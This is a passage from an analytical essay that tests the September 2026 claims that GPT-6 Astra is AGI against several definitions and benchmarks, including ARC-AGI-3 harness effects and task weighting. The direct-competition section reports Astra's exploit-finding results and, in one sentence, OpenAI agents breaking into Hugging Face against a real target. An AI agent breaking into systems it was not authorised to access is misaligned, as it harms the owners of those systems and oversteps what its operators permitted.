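| Generalist, 50 + 50 units, laundry training undoes a fifth as much | 40 | 15.8% |
| Specialist, but only 50 units of protein data exist | 50 | 14.1% |
| Generalist, 200 + 200 units, no transfer | 200 | 7.1% |

With the same total budget, the specialist does better in this model unless training on the other task is at least as useful as training on proteins. The argument by Goldfeder and colleagues is strongest in this case, and their example fits it, since folding shirts probably teaches a system very little about molecules. They also cite research on networks that learn several tasks at once. Such training can improve performance when the tasks share a structure, but it can also cause "negative transfer"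 when they compete for the network's capacity or require conflicting changes to its parameters. AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that transformed protein structure prediction, was specialized in both design and training.

The result changes if data on the task are scarcer than computing power. If there are only 50 units of protein data, the specialist can't use the rest of its budget, and a generalist that learns anything helpful elsewhere will beat it. LeCun describes this situation himself in his conversation with Manyika. He says the models that work well for proteins are highly specialised, but he hopes for more generic ones. When an experiment yields little data, he would rely on transfer, starting from a model that has learned from many other sources and then adjusting it to the experiment.

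More resources can also outweigh specialisation, as in the last row of the table. A specialist with the same 400 units would do even better, with an error of 5%, but superhuman performance only requires beating people. The argument from limited resources therefore shows that a general system will usually need more resources than a specialist of the same quality, but it doesn't rule out a general system that surpasses people at every task.

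Goldfeder and colleagues have other reasons to expect specialists to outperform generalists. In biology, a generalist organism has traits that suit several environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them. In computer science, researchers have proved that planning is intractable in the worst case, so an agent that restricts itself to certain environments can avoid calculations that a more general agent might face. Both are good reasons to expect generality to have drawbacks. But Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that the worst case doesn't make planning impossible in practice. People can't solve the worst cases either, yet they plan well enough to run airlines.

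They allow one exception to the prediction about proteins and laundry. A general system could match the specialist if it contained specialised parts, as in networks that send each question to a suitable subset of their parameters. With this exception they concede most of what a defender of general AI wants. Legg and Hutter define an agent by its behaviour, whatever is inside it, and Yudkowsky likewise writes in his reply for MIRI that it matters little whether we picture a system as one agent or a hundred if it acts coherently. A system that contained both specialists and always used the right one would dominate them both, equalling each at its own task and beating it at the other. It would cost about as much as the two together, so a laboratory that needed only the protein specialist would have no reason to pay for the laundry specialist as well.

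### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI). An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills. Like Chollet, they prefer measuring learning to using a checklist of finished skills, but they reject his view that people should be the benchmark, because a machine that improves through self-play or simulation doesn't need to imitate anyone.

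Goldfeder and colleagues require a good definition to be feasible, consistent and measurable, and argue that existing definitions of AGI fail. They consider Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because no finite system can do well in all computable environments. They consider Hendrycks and colleagues' inconsistent because its standard is a well-educated adult, who isn't general. The first objection is partly misplaced, since universal intelligence is a scale, and a system can have a score on it without doing well in every environment. The second is mainly about the word "general". Goldfeder and colleagues reply that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field, and that a goal modelled on people leaves out valuable things that people can't do. This is a fair criticism of a test that gives no credit for abilities people lack, but it would apply equally if the test had a different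 name.

The goal Goldfeder and colleagues propose, SAI, is at least as ambitious as most versions of AGI. A system that could learn to beat people at every human task would, once it had learned them all, outperform people at everything they do. If the no free lunch theorem made AGI impossible, it would make SAI impossible too, because when all problems count equally, a system that learns quickly on some problems learns slowly on others. Goldfeder and colleagues avoid this by counting only useful tasks, but anyone who defines AGI can do the same.

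They don't define utility, and they describe its exact definition as largely separate from their argument. But the definition determines which system adapts faster. Suppose system J learns nine tasks in an hour each and needs 100 hours for a tenth, while system K needs eight hours for every task. If the tasks are weighted equally, J takes 10.9 hours on average and K takes 8, so K is more adaptable, even though J is eight times as fast on nine of the ten tasks. J is more adaptable only if the tenth task has less than about 7% of the weight.

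## The September 2026 claims about GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a language model that can also operate a computer. Within days, OpenAI's president and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia both announced that AGI had arrived. Neither specified which tasks counted or how much each one counted, and without those details, nobody could say even whether system J or system K adapts faster. But a good deal of evidence about Astra is public, so we can test the claim under each meaning they might have had in mind.

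### The claims and the first replies

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at the launch that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Asked whether Astra marked the arrival of AGI, he answered "I think it might be about this model", as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, where he called AGI "blurry" and said that the model to cross most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next one.

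Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, was more definite, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia sold OpenAI the chips that trained Astra and invested $30 billion in it in February. Huang could still be right, but Nvidia's financial interest is a reason to ask him for evidence.

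The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, compared Astra against many proposed tests of general intelligence. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold. The Next Web says Brockman was using OpenAI's definition, systems generally smarter than humans. Even if he was, that definition doesn't specify what the systems are smarter at or which humans they are smarter than.

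OpenAI's charter defines AGI more exactly, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* quotes this definition and adds that OpenAI made no formal claim to AGI in its launch materials.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, complained that Huang had given neither evidence nor definitions. In Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, he calls the announcement an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat" and says that Astra falls short of conventional definitions. He is plainly right about the missing evidence and definitions, but whether Astra falls short depends on which definitions one considers conventional.

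### Astra against published standards

No test of AGI is generally accepted, so the AGI Society's comparison, dated 10 September, covers proposals from several decades. Alan Turing's Imitation Game requires a machine to converse as a person would. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain from the machine's design. The only evidence for both tests comes from earlier GPT models, and nobody has directly tested Astra on some of the other abilities researchers have proposed.

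Some of the proposed tests require a body. In the coffee test, named after the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar home. A language model can't take this test on its own. Whether that counts against its intelligence depends on whether intelligence includes physical skill.

Marcus relies on ten tasks that he chose with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. They agreed that doing at least eight would be strong evidence of a system's generality. By Marcus's count, Astra can do one or two. But the ten include writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, so nearly every person would fail too. Passing the test would therefore suggest that a system surpasses people, but failing it is weaker evidence that the system falls short of them.

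Forrester, a research and consulting firm, reached the opposite conclusion from Marcus. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, it said that Astra meets its definition of the lowest of four stages of AGI, which it had published 13 months earlier. Publishing a definition in advance is good practice, but it doesn't make the definition right, and Forrester itself judged whether Astra met it.

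GDPval, a test OpenAI published in September 2025, comes close to measuring AGI as the company's charter defines it, because it consists of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* found no GDPval score for Astra in the launch announcement or the accompanying safety document. As the post acknowledges, a high score wouldn't have proved AGI, since the test consists of single tasks and most jobs involve work that continues for months.

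| Standard | What it requires | Result for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation Game | Conversation like a person's | Evidence only from earlier GPT models |
| Lovelace Test | A creation its designers can't account for | Evidence only from earlier GPT models |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Working out unfamiliar games | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| Marcus and Brundage's tasks | At least eight out of ten | One or two, by Marcus's count |
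| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | No GDPval score at launch |
| Forrester's definition | The lowest of four stages of AGI | Met, in Forrester's judgement |

Some researchers think AI passed the threshold long before Astra. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that AI already had human-level intelligence. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig announced that AGI had arrived, because language models could do things they had no direct training for. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Agüera y Arcas tells Musser that predicting the next word requires a great deal of knowledge about the world, so a model that masters language can take on an open-ended set of tasks.

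Musser's distinction between how general a system is and how well it performs accounts for much of this disagreement. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Even if they agree on every test result, someone who means only generality by AGI can date it to 2023, while someone who also requires performance above the human level can deny that it has arrived.

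### ARC-AGI-3 and its two scores

Astra's most often cited result came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles in which players must discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. Humans solve essentially all of them, so the more interesting comparison is how many actions a player needs on each level.

Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. Live Science reports that it took 51.7% fewer actions per level on average than the people who solved those levels. Testers beat the median on about half the levels on average, so Astra was probably more consistent than most of them. But the best testers may still have been more efficient than Astra, because beating the median only requires beating half of them.

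ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, said this wasn't proof of AGI because the games, unlike the real world, are closed and follow fixed rules. The action count also leaves out everything that happened before the game began. Joscha Bach, a pioneer of AGI research, told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to devour the entire internet first. Chollet's measure, which inspired these benchmarks, would count that earlier experience against Astra, but it would also have to count the years a human tester has spent learning about the world.

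Astra scored 99.9% with one harness and 62.7% with the standard one because only the first keeps its reasoning from one move to the next. The standard harness discards the reasoning after every move, so Astra has to work out again what it had concluded about the game. ARC Prize does this so that it can test models from different companies in the same way.

An agent is the whole rule for choosing actions, so a harness that changes what the rule can use changes the agent. The two runs therefore tested two agents that share a model, and "GPT-6 Astra" names only the model. The 37-point gap between the agents is too large to ignore when ranking Astra against anything else.

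Which agent to rank depends on the comparison. It makes sense to use the same harness when comparing Astra with rival models, because each rival might also gain from one designed for it. The harness that keeps the reasoning seems fairer for a comparison with people, since no human tester has to forget their conclusions after every move. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* warns that test-takers can look stupid only because the procedure is unfamiliar or they have trouble perceiving the questions. A harness that erases a player's reasoning could also make the player look less intelligent than it is.

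People also do better with aids, such as the record of their moves they had in the hidden-token test. If Astra may use whatever its maker can build around it, a fair comparison should at least let people take notes.

The same question comes up when several systems work together. Shortly after the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra helped formalize and verify it. The AGI Society rightly separates what OpenAI's systems can do together from what Astra can do. A claim that OpenAI's systems as a group are more intelligent than people would be about a different agent from Astra.

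### Four meanings of "more intelligent than humans"

Suppose that somebody says Astra is more intelligent than humans. They could mean any of these:

1. Astra does better than people in every possible environment.
2. Astra does better than people at every task on a stated list.
3. Astra has a higher weighted average than people over a stated list of tasks.
4. Astra beats people in direct competition.

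**Every possible environment.** No agent can meet this standard, because no agent dominates another once every environment counts. People therefore can't be more intelligent than Astra, or than a frog, in this sense either. Astra's failure to meet this standard proves nothing about the other three meanings.

Astra could do better than people at **every task on a list**, and this is easy to test once somebody has written the list. A single task at which people do better is enough to refute the claim. PC Gamer reported that OpenAI posted the slogan "Anything you can do on a computer, Astra can do for you" at the launch. Taken literally, the slogan covers a very long list of tasks, but OpenAI claims in it only that Astra can do them, not that it does them better than people.

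The published results don't support the slogan. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a process with many steps. People would fail some of these tasks too, and a proper comparison would need their results, but they are very unlikely to fail every task that Astra fails. Even on ARC-AGI-3, where it did so well, Astra didn't beat the median tester on 4% of the levels.

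The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in "virtually all domains" of interest, which allows for exceptions. This is a more sensible standard, because nobody would deny that a system is superintelligent just because it lost one game. But the number of exceptions depends on how we divide the domains. Suppose a system surpasses people in all of mathematics and in no physical work. If we divide mathematics into 20 domains and count physical work as one, the system is ahead in 20 domains out of 21, or 95%. If we count mathematics as one domain and divide physical work into 20, it is ahead in 5%. Dividing a subject more finely gives it more weight, so this definition also contains a choice of weights.

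**A weighted average** can rank a system above people even if it does worse at some tasks. To test such a claim, we need the weights, and results for people and the system on the same tasks. The September claims didn't include such an average for Astra, but two of its results can illustrate the calculation. It scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. Suppose a person with no advanced mathematics scores 0% there and 100% on ARC-AGI-3. The table shows the averages for different weights.

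| Weight of ARC-AGI-3 | Person | Astra, standard harness | Astra, reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0 | 80.2 | 98.8 |
| 80% | 80.0 | 69.7 | 99.4 |
| 100% | 100.0 | 62.7 | 99.9 |

With the standard harness, the person ranks higher if ARC-AGI-3 carries more than about 72% of the weight. If Astra keeps its reasoning, it ranks higher unless ARC-AGI-3 carries at least 99.9% of the weight. These two benchmarks are an unfair selection, because models do unusually well at mathematics and developers had been working on ARC-AGI-3 for months. Adding the coffee test could reverse the result again.

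The charter's definition resembles an average weighted by economic value, but a system can outperform people at most of the work and still have a lower average. Suppose that three kinds of work make up 30%, 30% and 40% of the economy. People score 0.8 at each, and a system scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The system is better at 60% of the work by value, so it meets the charter's standard if it is autonomous enough. Its weighted average is 0.58, compared with 0.8 for people.

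Astra's scores on office tasks are relevant to the charter's definition but aren't enough to determine whether Astra meets it. The scores are success rates, and Astra outperforms people only if its success rate is higher than theirs. A score of 41.4% would be superhuman on a test where experts score 30%, but poor on one where a trainee scores 95%.

**Direct competition.** Contests such as chess games, negotiations and attacks on computer networks have winners, so this meaning is also testable. But an agent can win without being broadly capable, as Deep Blue did at chess. The winner can also lose to someone the loser beats, as with agents D, E and F, each of which beats one of the other two and loses to the other.

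The evidence for Astra here is indirect. According to OpenAI, it scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of skill at breaking into software, and found and used two previously unknown flaws in Google's V8 browser engine. That suggests it would be a formidable attacker, but neither result came from a contest with people who were fighting back. The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 attacked a real target, but they ran on other models. Human defenders can also use AI, so a realistic contest might set Astra against people who are using Astra too. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had used it to search its own systems for vulnerabilities and help fix them.

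### Which humans, and under what conditions

"Humans" is as vague as "more intelligent". Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with a well-educated adult, ARC Prize with its median tester, and Marcus and Brundage partly with Nobel Prize winners. In the example with two benchmarks, the person ranks above Astra only if ARC-AGI-3 has more than about 72% of the weight. Replacing that person with a mathematician who solves half the FrontierMath problems lowers the threshold to about 56%.

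A group of testers can solve every ARC-AGI-3 environment even if no single tester solves them all. If ten people each had an independent 70% chance of solving a given environment, the probability that at least one of them would solve it would be 99.9994%. A system can therefore do better than every member of a group but worse than the group as a whole.

Huang has drawn this distinction himself. In March 2026, six months before Astra, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AI had already achieved AGI. He had in mind an agent that could create an app briefly worth a billion dollars. But R&D World reports that he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. By his account, AI had matched a successful founder but not a successful organization. The comparison is fairest between one agent and one person, or between many agents and a company.

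The comparison also depends on how much time is allowed. OpenAI says that Astra did a job search in 2 minutes and 51 seconds that would take a person five hours, according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*. That is about 105 times as fast. With a ten-minute limit only Astra would finish, but with a full day the two would tie if their results were equally good. Ben Goertzel, another pioneer of AGI research, told Musser that Astra did nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster. Whether he considers Astra more intelligent than himself at such tasks depends on whether he counts speed as part of intelligence, as Hendrycks and colleagues do.

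A claim that Astra surpasses humans has to mean humans without Astra, because someone with access to it can hand it any task and pass on the answer. Apart from the small delay, that person should be able to do at least as well as Astra alone, though in practice people may use it badly or overrule it when it is right. The claim should also specify whether the humans may use other tools, such as search engines, calculators and older AI models.

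Cost can reverse a ranking too. Suppose a system solves 60% of tasks at $5 per attempt, a person solves 80% at $50 per attempt, and trying a failed task again doesn't help. With $1,000 and an unlimited supply of tasks, the system solves 120 and the person 16. If there are only 20 tasks, the system solves 12 and the person still solves 16. The system is therefore the better choice for sorting a huge pile of routine documents, but the person is the better choice for diagnosing 20 patients.
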